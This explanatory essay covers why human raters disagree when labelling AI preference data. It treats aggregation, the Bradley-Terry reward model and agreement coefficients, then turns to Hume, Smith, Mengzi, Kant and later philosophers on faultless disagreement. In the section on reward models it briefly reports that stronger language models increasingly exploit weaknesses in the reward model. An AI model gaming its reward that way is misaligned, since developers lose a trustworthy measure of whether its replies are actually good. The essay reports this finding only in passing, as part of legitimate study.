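# How Evaluative Judgements Vary Across Raters, and What That Means for AI Preference Data

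## What raters are asked to judge and how their answers train AI systems

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. This doesn't teach them which of several fluent replies they should give a user. Developers therefore add a stage of training based on evaluative judgements, which are judgements that something is good, bad, fitting or unfitting, rather than reports of fact. They pay or invite raters (also called annotators or labellers) to choose the better of two replies, and the recorded choices form preference data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the best-known way of using this data. The developer collects comparisons, trains a reward model to predict them, and then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement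 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a user writes that their father died on Tuesday and that they don't know what to do. In reply A, the gentle one, the model offers condolences, tells the user that very little has to happen today and asks whether anyone is with them. In reply B, the blunt one, it goes straight to a list of tasks: get the death certificate, ring a funeral director, tell the bank. Of five raters who read both replies, three choose A and two choose B. Checking facts won't settle their disagreement, and developers rely on raters most in cases like this. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives "Which tone is kinder?" as a typical question for which developers use preferences because there is no right answer to check.

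### The instructions and the label

Developers commonly buy labels from a data vendor, and the two agree beforehand on written instructions that define what "better" means. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Outsiders seldom see them, but OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, with pages of guidance on ranking replies by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Raters using such guidance on the bereavement pair would have to judge mostly on helpfulness, since both replies are truthful and neither is obviously harmful.

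Instructions can also ask raters quite different questions. "Which reply do you prefer?" yields an own-reaction label, which records the rater's personal response. "Which reply would most grieving people prefer?" yields a predicted-reaction label. If the instructions require the model to acknowledge a loss before giving practical advice, and the rater only checks which reply obeys that rule, the result is a rule label. A rater who finds condolences from a machine cloying could honestly choose B for the first question and A for the other two. The stored label does not show which question the rater answered, and Lambert lists whether raters follow the instructions or their own values as an open question.

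The form of the answer also affects what the data records. Some developers use a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, so raters had to prefer one reply. For training, developers usually reduce either scale to a single bit, with one reply marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". This discards the strength of the preference and any reason the rater had for it. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so both replies to the mourner might be poor.

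### From five labels to one score

The developer now has three labels for A and two for B. Combining them is called aggregation. The simplest method, majority vote, stores one record in which A wins, the same record that a unanimous vote for A would produce. Another option is to keep all five labels and fit the reward model to them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that developers also filter out or give less weight to items on which raters disagree a lot. The bereavement pair might then have little or no effect on training.

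A reward model gives each reply a single number, r. The classical way to connect those numbers to raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches one as A's score rises above B's. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The developer trains the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the comparisons.

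With all five labels kept, the fit for the bereavement pair is easy to work out. If p is the probability of choosing A, the log-likelihood of three votes for A and two for B is 3 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3/p = 2/(1 − p), so p = 0.6. Turning the formula round then gives the gap:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

Any 60:40 split gives the same gap, about 0.41. A four-to-one split would give ln 4, about 1.39. Under majority vote, the single record "A wins" has no finite best fit, because a larger gap always makes it more probable. Only other comparisons and the limits of training restrict the gap. Other comparisons always affect the result in a real dataset, since the reward model has to score a great many prompts with one set of parameters. The value 0.41 is therefore the best fit to the 60:40 labels alone, and the model may not learn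 exactly that gap.

The same number can also result from raters disagreeing with each other or from each rater wavering. The gap is 0.41 if three of five raters would always choose A and the other two never would. It is also 0.41 if each of the five would choose A six times out of ten.

The last step does not involve raters. The language model writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If a narrow majority of raters, say three in five, prefer a gentle reply to a mourner over a blunt one, the gentle reply scores higher, and the model can learn to give it almost every time rather than three times in five.

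### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. Five raters make ten pairs. On the bereavement comparison, three raters chose A and two chose B, so three pairs agree on A and one agrees on B, for a total of four out of ten. Raters choosing at random would agree in five pairs on average. But a three-to-two split is the lowest agreement five people can reach on a two-way choice, and one item is weak evidence of how often raters agree. Researchers therefore compute agreement over many items and correct for chance.

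The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines it as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs that set a gentle reply against a blunt one:

| | Rater 2 chooses gentle | Rater 2 chooses blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses gentle | 50 | 20 |
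| Rater 1 chooses blunt | 10 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 50 + 20 = 70 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.70. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates chance agreement (p_e) by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. Rater 1 chose the gentle reply 70% of the time and Rater 2 chose it 60% of the time, so p_e = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, which means the raters' agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect.

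Kappa can fall while raw agreement rises. If each rater chose the gentle reply in 90 of 100 pairs and they agreed on 84, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, and kappa would drop to about 0.11. A low kappa may therefore reflect a lopsided set of items as much as disagreement between raters.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement rather than agreement. The formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e. D_o stands for how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e for how much they would disagree if they labelled at random. *Rating Roulette* (2025) defines alpha as a measure that works for any number of raters and any kind of scale, even when labels are missing. That suits preference data, where each rater usually sees a small part of the whole. James calls alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label everything, but the two can differ slightly because alpha pools the raters' label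 shares before computing chance disagreement. In the table above, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats an agreement score of 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong, though James warns that no such threshold is universally accepted. Preference data can fall well short of these levels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair and could answer that they had no preference. They gave the same answer 59% of the time, and kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.40. The two students chose opposite replies in only 19% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or at least one had no preference.

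### Four reasons for a split

An agreement coefficient does not show why raters differ. There are at least four possible explanations for the differences among the five raters who read the replies to the mourner.

One of the raters may have clicked the wrong button or skimmed. The task may also have been unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and the bereavement pair separates those readings. Raters who took the word to mean "actionable" would choose the list of tasks even if they agreed with everyone else about what is kind.

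A rater may also lack a stable opinion, and survey researchers distinguish two forms of this. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers because they were asked. A constructed preference is formed while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, a rater who happened to notice the word "Tuesday" and thought of the funeral might choose B today and A next week.

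The remaining possibility is that the raters really do differ in sentiment, in the eighteenth-century sense of a felt response of approval or disapproval. In that case, two of the five read carefully, understood the question, and still find the gentle reply intrusive and the blunt one respectful. They would give the same answer if asked again.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort actual ratings into these categories. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to measurement failures such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether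 Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The count supports only narrow conclusions. The researchers picked cases in which people contradicted themselves, which nearly rules out stable differences of taste, so the single "genuine" case doesn't show how often two raters disagree about sentiment. They also assigned causes largely by content, treating a greeting as something nobody could have views about, though the person who gave "Hello" a 10 may just have been bored.

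Still, the distinction matters in practice because each cause calls for a different remedy. Developers should discard slips and rewrite unclear instructions. When a rater's opinion is unstable, they should give it less weight or ask a better question. They should not discard differences in sentiment as noise, because these are information about people.

### Occasions, people and questions

Developers need a label to hold beyond the moment the rater gave it. A label generalises across occasions if the same rater would repeat it later, across people if other raters share it, and across questions if it still holds when the question changes, for instance from asking for a choice to asking for a score.

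A rater's label can stay the same across occasions even when most other raters disagree with it, as may happen with the rater who dislikes gentle replies. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "actionable" is also consistent, so repeating the item will never expose the misunderstanding, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, though changing the question might. Kappa and alpha, as researchers ordinarily compute them, measure only agreement between raters. A group could therefore reach a high kappa in March and an equally high one in June with many of its verdicts reversed.

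Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest how much a label can depend on the question. Their students also rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5, at a different time from the direct comparison. The preference implied by those ratings matched the same student's direct choice in 60% of cases. Most mismatches involved a tie under one method but not the other, and outright reversals came to 12%.

RLHF relies on all three kinds of generalisation at once. Raters work for a few weeks under one set of instructions, and other people later use the finished model to discuss other topics. One question Lambert considers unsettled is whether labels that people give at work carry over to the people who use the model.

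### Where developers still use human labels

Much of this training no longer needs a rater. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts learned reward models with programs that compute rewards by checking whether an answer matches or the tests pass. These programs are cheap and consistent, and they leave the model fewer loopholes than learned reward models do. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, or on tasks graded against a written rubric, is now a standard stage of training. Language models have also taken over some of the comparisons from human raters, in large part because AI feedback costs less. Lambert puts the cost of a human label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at under a cent, but says AI labels have not completely replaced human ones.

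Raters are left mostly with cases like the bereavement pair, since open-ended helpfulness, as *What Broke & Why* concedes, is mostly hard for a program to check. The chip company NVIDIA's unusually detailed documentation of its Nemotron models shows how the work is divided between programs and raters. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA made checkable rewards the primary stage of reinforcement learning, then applied RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it trained several specialist "teacher" models and had Super, the larger of the two models, learn from them. One specialist, the alignment teacher, learned chat mainly through RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. It was the teacher for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. These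 percentages don't measure how much of the finished model's manner comes from raters.

Reward models have also changed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that stronger language models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model. To counter this, it uses a larger, generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a pair of replies before scoring them. This model can judge by several stated principles at once, but only its overall scores served as the reward. Human choices still influence such a system, but less directly, through the reward model's training data. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned to reproduce preference rankings and helpfulness scores from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, along with votes from the public comparison site Arena and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same collection, so one group of raters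 can shape the tone of several models.

Outside training, human comparisons are still used to rank finished models. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to companies. Ghafouri and colleagues write that preference data also remains central to safety training and personalisation. Lambert writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

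## Hume and Smith on feeling as the basis of judgement

Some of the five raters who read the two replies to a mourner will have chosen one because it felt right. The Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith argued in the 1750s that all judgements of beauty and propriety start with such a feeling. Both also proposed ways to correct it, Smith by imagining a spectator with no stake in the case and Hume by consulting good critics. If either correction works, a label that began as one rater's reaction could hold for other people too.

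### Approving as sharing a feeling

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), starts from sympathy, which he defines as fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and resentment. We cannot feel another person's pain directly, so even when our brother is on the rack, we can only imagine what we would feel in his place. Sympathy therefore depends more on a person's situation than on the emotion they show. We blush for a rude man who feels no shame, and a furious stranger repels us until we learn what provoked him.

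Hume had described sympathy as closer to contagion, with emotions passing between people as a vibration passes between strings. Smith's spectator instead imagines his own response to the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that the spectator may find that this response differs from the other person's, and the difference gives him something to judge by.

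Smith turns this comparison into a definition in the third chapter. To approve of a feeling as suited to its cause is the same thing as noticing that one fully shares it. Someone who laughs along at a joke can't deny that the laughter is proper, and someone who only smiles will find loud laughter excessive. Smith supports the definition with a comparison to opinions:

1. To approve of an opinion is to adopt it.
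2. Approving of a feeling works in the same way.
3. So to approve of a feeling is to find that one shares it.

The first premise is too strong. A doctor can approve of a colleague's diagnosis as reasonable given the evidence at the time and still reject it because a later test came back negative. Likewise, it should be possible to think someone's grief is fitting without feeling grief oneself.

Smith saw this second difficulty, and his example is very close to the bereavement pair. A stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and we learn that his father has just died. We approve of his grief even if we are busy and feel almost nothing. We know from experience that we would sympathise if we stopped to picture his situation. Smith bases our approval on this "conditional sympathy".

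The repair changes the theory more than Smith admits. Approval now depends on a prediction of what one would feel with proper attention, and that prediction can be wrong. For preference labels, this is mostly an improvement. A tired rater can choose the gentle reply because such replies usually move them, and they are more likely to make the same choice next week than if they had followed their mood that afternoon. But raters are still predicting only their own feelings. Smith writes "we" throughout and largely assumes that his readers would feel alike.

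Smith says that a person judges another's sight by his own sight and another's resentment by his own resentment, and adds, "I neither have, nor can have, any other way of judging about them."

### Poems and misfortunes

In the fourth chapter Smith separates two kinds of case. In the first, two people judge something that has no special connection with either of them, such as a mountain, a poem, a mathematical proof or the conduct of a third person. Both look at it from the same position, so neither has to imagine being the other. If they still respond differently, Smith attributes this to unequal attention or acuteness and does not allow for a plain difference of taste. We admire the critic who notices what we had overlooked and guides our feelings. Disagreement about such things does little harm, and friends can hold opposite views of a picture without quarrelling.

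Other objects, such as a misfortune or an injury, affect one party in particular. Here a lack of shared feeling is hard to forgive, and both sides have to work to prevent it. The spectator tries to imagine every detail of the sufferer's distress, but his feeling is weaker because he keeps thinking of his own safety. The sufferer wants sympathy, so he shows only as much grief as others can share, less to an acquaintance than to a friend and less still to strangers. Their feelings never match exactly, but Smith thinks it is enough for social life that they harmonise.

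A rater can judge the wording of a reply to a mourner as one judges any composition, but whether the reply fits depends on a loss the rater has not suffered. If Smith is right, the rater's imagined grief is weaker than the mourner's, so a rater who relies on it may find condolences excessive that the mourner would welcome. Two raters could also disagree only because one imagined the situation more fully. That disagreement would be neither a mistake nor a difference in sentiment, and a few more minutes on the item might remove it.

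### The impartial spectator

If each person uses themselves as the standard for judging others, there are as many standards as people. Smith looks for a correction in how people judge their own conduct. He argues that someone who grew up alone could no more judge whether his feelings were proper than whether his face was beautiful, because he would have no mirror for either. Other people's reactions provide that mirror. But actual onlookers are often ignorant or biased, so we learn to imagine a fair and well-informed one and ask whether that person could share our motives. Later philosophers developed this imagined onlooker into ideal observer theory.

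The same exercise corrects our view of other people's interests. Smith notes that the mountains outside his window look smaller than the room he is writing in, and he can compare their sizes properly only by imagining himself equally far from both. His moral example is an earthquake that swallows China. A humane European would express his sorrow and then sleep soundly, whereas the prospect of losing his little finger tomorrow would keep him awake. Yet he would be horrified at sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this. He credits conscience, the imagined spectator who sees the man as only one of a multitude. A person's strong first reaction can thus conflict with his considered judgement.

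Smith's distinction between praise and praiseworthiness rests on this gap. Praise consists of the feelings other people have about us, and praiseworthiness concerns the feelings they ought to have. A woman who paints her face should take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion. A man who acted well when nobody was looking can enjoy the approval he would have received if people had known. A litigant who has bribed all the judges learns nothing about the merits of his case from a unanimous verdict.

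Raters' votes are praise in this sense. Suppose all five raters vote for a reply to the mourner because it sounds calm and competent, and none of them notices that it names the wrong office for registering a death. They have praised a reply that isn't praiseworthy, and a reward model trained on their votes would still learn to score it highly.

Smith adds that people need the agreement of others most when they are least sure of their own judgement. Poets can never be certain that they have written well, and he reports that the cool reception of *Phèdre* made Racine give up writing for the stage. Mathematicians can check their work, and the two greatest mathematicians Smith had known seemed not to mind neglect at all.

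### Whether the spectator escapes custom

The imagined spectator has no stake and knows the facts, which deals with bias and ignorance. But a whole society may share a habit of feeling, and Part V of Smith's book contains much of the evidence that such habits are deeply rooted. Smith explains custom by association. Once people have often seen two things together, one seems wrong without the other, even if nothing else connected them. A suit looks shabby without its usual button. A Doric capital seems to belong on a column eight diameters high, and an Ionic one on a column of nine. The French write tragedies in a metre that English readers find comic. Most people don't know other periods well enough to notice this, so they take their own rules for rules of reason. Smith does not reduce beauty entirely to custom, as the Jesuit Claude Buffier had. He says that some colours please at first sight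 and that a form's usefulness also makes it pleasing.

Smith thinks custom influences moral judgements less than other judgements, since no upbringing could make anyone approve of Nero. Custom mainly shifts the point at which conduct counts as proper. Politeness that would seem like effeminate flattery in Russia would seem rude at the French court. Many of these comparisons rest on travellers' anecdotes, and modern surveys are a better guide to such differences.

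Smith's worst example of custom's effect on moral judgement is infanticide. Almost all the Greek states allowed parents to abandon newborns to hunger or wild beasts. According to Smith, custom had made the practice so familiar that Aristotle thought magistrates should often encourage it and Plato never condemned it.

The example is awkward for Smith's own theory. Plato had no stake in any particular infant and knew what happened to the abandoned ones, so he met Smith's two conditions for the spectator, yet he still got the answer wrong. He needed distance from his upbringing, and Smith offers no procedure for gaining it. In the 1790 edition, for which he reworked these chapters, Smith also concedes that the imagined spectator speaks up only "with fear and hesitation" when every real spectator is on the other side.

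In Smith's defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spectator as a product of society that, once internalised, lets a person stand apart from that society and criticise it. Smith did this himself in the same Part V, where he calls the Europeans who enslaved Africans "the refuse of the jails of Europe" at a time when Britain's slave trade was legal and profitable. He appealed to feelings his readers already had, such as admiration for courage under suffering and contempt for brutality. An Athenian could have criticised the custom of abandoning infants in the same way, by appealing to the ordinary pity for infants that Smith says even an enemy soldier feels.

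So the spectator can criticise a society's practices where its feelings conflict with one another, but has little basis for criticism where they all agree. Smith also argues that no society could survive if its general conduct were as bad as infanticide. This rules out total corruption but is compatible with any number of particular abuses. A rater who tries to imagine an impartial reader will probably imagine one from their own country. The effort may keep haste or a personal dislike of chatbots from affecting the label, but it won't do much to reduce the influence of the rater's country.

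### Hume's case against leaving every taste alone

David Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) by claiming that people disagree about taste more than they notice. Everyone praises elegance and propriety in writing, because the words themselves express praise, but the agreement vanishes when critics turn to particular works. Similarly, raters may all want a "helpful" reply and then choose different ones. In science, Hume thinks, people disagree more over general claims than particular cases, and explaining the terms often ends the dispute.

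Hume then sets out a sceptical argument. Of a thousand different opinions on one subject, only one can be true, because an opinion refers to something outside itself. A sentiment does not, so a thousand people can have different sentiments about the same object and all be right. On this view, looking for real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter.

Hume accepts much of the sceptical view of taste, including the claim that beauty exists only in the mind. But he points out that anyone who thought John Ogilby, a minor poet, was Milton's equal would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He says people treat all tastes as equal only when the objects they are comparing are nearly equal. This shows that hardly anyone accepts the sceptical conclusion, but it doesn't by itself show that the conclusion is false.

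Hume's better argument starts from Homer, who pleased audiences in Athens and Rome and still pleases readers in Paris and London, despite every change of government, religion and language. Hume infers that certain qualities are naturally suited to please human beings, and that when they fail to please someone, the cause is a defect or a distraction, as when a man with a fever can't judge flavours. So although a sentiment cannot be false, it can be poor evidence of how the object would affect a person in good condition.

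The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* adds a reason for wanting a judgement of beauty to be more than a report of sentiment. If "this is beautiful" meant only that the speaker felt pleasure, other people couldn't use a critic's verdict to predict whether they would feel it too. A label that records only the rater's own reaction has the same limitation unless there is some reason to think that others will react alike.

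### The key, the thong and the true judge

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to show how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask with a good reputation. Both say the wine is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. The company laughs at both. When they empty the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

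Hume calls the kinsmen's ability delicacy, the capacity to notice every ingredient even in small amounts. Each kinsman missed what the other found, and most people missed both, so a majority vote would have found no fault in the wine. The key confirms that the wine tasted of iron, but nothing in the cask confirms that this taste makes wine worse.

Hume wants general rules to vindicate a critic of art, as the key found in the barrel vindicated the wine tasters in his story. A critic facing a stubborn opponent should first point to a work in which some quality is obvious and the opponent admits its effect. The critic then shows that the disputed work has the same quality in a fainter form. If the opponent still feels nothing, he must conclude that the fault is his own.

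Hume says a true judge has five qualities, the first of which is delicacy. The second is practice, since a beginner's feelings are confused. Even an expert should go over a work more than once, because some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. The third is comparison, because a person who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting. The fourth is freedom from prejudice, which includes the ability to take the position of the work's intended audience. The fifth is good sense, which lets the judge see how the parts fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of people with all five qualities.

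Few raters work under the conditions Hume describes. He asks for a calm mind, full attention and repeated reading, and raters paid by the item have a reason to skip all three. He also asks the judge to adopt the position of the intended audience. A rater who did so would in effect be predicting that audience's reaction instead of reporting their own.

### Two differences that no standard removes

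Hume concedes that even good judges will differ, for two reasons. The first is temperament. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some readers prize conciseness while others enjoy ornament. The second is the manners and opinions of an age or country. He thinks comedy doesn't transfer easily from one age or country to another, because a general audience can't set aside its own customs enough to enjoy unfamiliar ones. In such cases neither side is to blame and neither preference has authority over the other. He adds that these differences usually affect how much people admire a work, and seldom whether they think it good or bad.

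Hume makes an exception that weakens the second concession. He thinks readers should tolerate innocent differences of custom, such as princesses who fetch water from a well. But he counts it as a real flaw when a poet presents vicious conduct without disapproval, and he refuses to enter into the feelings of Homer's rougher heroes. His only test for telling innocent customs from vicious ones is the moral standards the reader is already confident in, which presumably come in part from the reader's age and country. Hume's contemptuous remarks about the Quran suggest that a critic who recommends freedom from prejudice can easily lack it.

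The distinction between defective and blameless differences still matters for the bereavement pair. The two raters who chose the blunt reply may have missed something, such as how a bare list of tasks can sound like a dismissal. Or they may like brevity and would want it in their own grief. Hume would correct the raters in the first case and accept their preference in the second, but the stored labels are the same in both cases.

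Hume's method for dealing with a bad critic suggests a way to tell whether a rater who prefers a blunt reply lacks delicacy or differs in temperament. Someone could point out the reply's dismissive tone, show the rater a more blatant example, and ask again. A rater who now notices the tone and switches probably lacked delicacy, while one who notices it and still prefers the blunt reply probably differs in temperament. The test is imperfect because some raters would switch just to be agreeable.

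### Defining good art and good judges by each other

Hume's critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle. In the best-known version of the charge, made by the philosopher Peter Kivy in 1967, good art is what good critics approve of, good critics are people with the five qualities, and people with the five qualities are those who approve of good art. If that is right, nobody can identify good critics without already knowing which works are good.

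Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, finds the charge most dangerous in the case of delicacy. Investigators can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art, and practice and comparison require only a wide acquaintance with works, good and bad. Delicacy is different, because it means noticing the qualities that naturally please or displease, and only someone's taste can reveal which qualities those are. Windsor thinks Hume has a way out, which runs in four steps:

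1. Some works win lasting and general approval across periods and countries.
2. Critics generalise from these works about which qualities please. The results are Hume's rules of art.
3. A person who can detect those qualities where others miss them has delicacy.
4. People with delicacy and the other four qualities judge whole works, including new ones.

The first step relies on the general public over time and gives the true judges no special role, so the argument isn't circular. Windsor illustrates the third step with Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which a disciple's receding hand is too large. Everyone agrees that the painting is great, so liking it doesn't set a viewer apart, but a viewer who notices the hand shows more delicacy than one who doesn't. The rules still can't replace the judges, because knowing about the hand is little help in assessing the painting as a whole.

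This answers the logical charge, but the evidence for the first step is much shakier, as Windsor partly admits. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, a revival historians usually credit to a single critic. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts the acclaim provided it becomes durable and general. But Hume never specifies for how many centuries, or in how many countries, a work must be admired, and his examples come almost entirely from the Western classics. Windsor suggests giving up the single standard and allowing several "worlds" of shared taste, each with its own principles and its own kind of good critic. A true judge's verdict can then hold for other people in the same world, but there is no reason to expect it to hold outside that world.

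Chatbot replies are also too new for any of them to have lasted. Letters of condolence might serve as models, though a friend's letter differs from a machine's reply in ways that matter to mourners. Without independent models like these, a developer that chose its best raters by their agreement with labels it already considered good would be reasoning in Kivy's circle.

### Why anyone else should care

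Jerrold Levinson, in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2002), asks why the preferences of true judges should matter to a person who isn't one, even if such judges exist and everyone knows who they are. Suppose someone who is happy with sentimental paintings of cottages learns that true judges prefer Caravaggio. That is a fact about what other people enjoy, and it isn't obvious why it should give that person a reason to do anything.

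Levinson answers by pointing to masterworks, whose long and wide appeal he takes as evidence that they can give unusually rewarding experiences. True judges are the people who can fully appreciate these works, so when they like another work, that is a sign it offers similar rewards. The cottage-lover therefore has a self-interested reason to follow them, because something better is probably available. Smith's remarks on admiration are similar. He thinks we trust the critic who leads our feelings because we find that we agree once we have looked again.

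The answer is convincing when people have time to learn. It is weaker when learning takes a lot of effort or when the difference comes from temperament, since a lover of brevity may never get much from ornate prose, however highly critics praise it. It hardly applies to the mourner, because someone who has just lost a father should not have to educate their taste before a reply can comfort them. The reactions that count are those of the people who will receive such a reply, and an expert's opinion is useful mainly for predicting those reactions.

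In *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*, Levinson later raised a problem for his own position. If everyone tried to become an ideal critic, people's tastes might converge and each person would lose what made their taste individual. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* rejects his proposed solutions and doubts that the problem is real. Hume's concession about temperament makes it less serious, because true judges with different temperaments would keep different favourites.

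### Mengzi's cook

The Confucian philosopher Mengzi had already argued for a common standard in the fourth century BCE, with fewer reservations. In *Mengzi* 6A7, he compares people to barley. Seed sown in the same place at the same time ripens together, and if the harvest is uneven, the cause is the soil, the rain or the farmer's work. Members of one kind are alike, he argues, and the sage and the ordinary person belong to the same kind.

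Mengzi then turns to taste. Everyone looks to the cook Yi Ya for flavour, which would make no sense if people's palates differed from one another's as much as human palates differ from those of dogs and horses. People also agree about the music of Master Kuang and the good looks of Zidu. Mengzi concludes that it would be strange if only hearts had nothing in common. He says that all hearts approve of order and righteousness, and that the sages were the first to discover this.

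Mengzi's sage resembles Hume's true judge, since both have a special grasp of something that human nature makes available to everyone. But Yi Ya proves his skill by pleasing the whole world, whereas Sancho's kinsmen proved theirs after the company had laughed at them. Mengzi identifies experts by general approval, so he avoids the circle in much the way Windsor says Hume does, but he depends even more than Hume on that approval really being general. His "everyone" can hardly have meant more than the people of the Chinese states he knew. Even if all palates did agree, it wouldn't follow that hearts do, because Mengzi links the two only by analogy, and people who like the same food often disagree about how to treat others.

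The passage also doesn't allow for blameless difference. Mengzi says that anyone who fails to see that Zidu is handsome has no eyes. He would presumably examine the upbringing and circumstances of the two raters who preferred the blunt reply, looking for whatever had stunted a response they would otherwise have shared. Hume would look for such a cause too, but he would accept that he might not find one.

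## Later philosophical accounts of disagreement in evaluation

Hume allowed that two people of good taste can differ without either being to blame. Philosophers have since asked whether that is possible. Of the five raters who read the replies to the mourner, Maya chose the gentle reply and thinks the blunt one does not suit the occasion, while Tom chose the blunt one and thinks it does. Both read carefully and understood the question, and both would answer the same way next week. Many people would say that neither has made a mistake.

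Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), defines a disagreement as faultless if one person believes a proposition, the other believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a short proof that no disagreement is faultless. The proof relies on the principles that "it is true that p" holds exactly when p does, and that believing something untrue is a mistake.

1. Tom believes that the blunt reply is fitting, and Maya believes that it is not.
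2. If it is fitting, Maya believes something untrue, so she has made a mistake.
3. If it is not fitting, Tom believes something untrue, so he has made a mistake.
4. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to either deny that Maya and Tom contradict each other or give up one of the principles. The choice affects how to interpret a three-to-two split among raters. If one of them is wrong, the vote might be evidence of which one, but if they are describing two different things, there is no disagreement for a vote to settle.

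### Simple subjectivism

On the simplest account, "the blunt reply is fitting" means "I approve of the blunt reply". Tom and Maya are each describing their own feelings, so both statements are true as long as each of them knows what they feel. The majority can't be wrong about the reply, because none of its members has made a claim about the reply itself.

G. E. Moore objected in *Ethics* (1912) that on such a view people never contradict each other on moral questions. If Tom says "I have a headache" and Maya says "I don't", they aren't disagreeing, yet they plainly seem to disagree about the blunt reply. One response is to replace "I" with a group. In a version Kölbel lists, the speaker reports their group's standard of taste. Two members of one group can then contradict each other, but people from different groups still can't. And if the group's standard is whatever most members accept,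 the majority is right by definition.

A better reply is that people can disagree without holding contradictory beliefs. In the 1930s the American philosopher Charles Stevenson pointed out that two people planning an evening together disagree when one wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert, because they can't both have their way. Maya and Tom are in a similar position if a developer is going to train one model on their answers. This explains why they would argue, but not why Tom would call Maya's verdict false, since nobody calls another person's wish to see a film false.

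### Kant's demand for everyone's agreement

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), accepted something like the simple account for what he called the agreeable. A man who says that wine from the Canaries is pleasant won't mind if a friend corrects him to "pleasant to me". But Kant thought it would be ridiculous to call a building "beautiful to me", because someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree. The speaker may know that others will disagree, so the demand is not a prediction and, unlike a predicted-reaction label, can't be refuted by counting other people's reactions.

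Kant had to explain how a feeling could justify demanding that others agree. He argues that the pleasure of beauty arises when imagination and understanding work together freely, without a concept that fixes what the object ought to be, and that it doesn't depend on any private interest in the object. Everyone capable of knowledge has these two faculties, so everyone could feel the pleasure, and a person who feels it may ask others to do so. Votes and rules can't replace the feeling. Kant writes that a hundred voices praising a poem would not compel his agreement, and that if its author cited famous critics in its favour, he would stop his ears.

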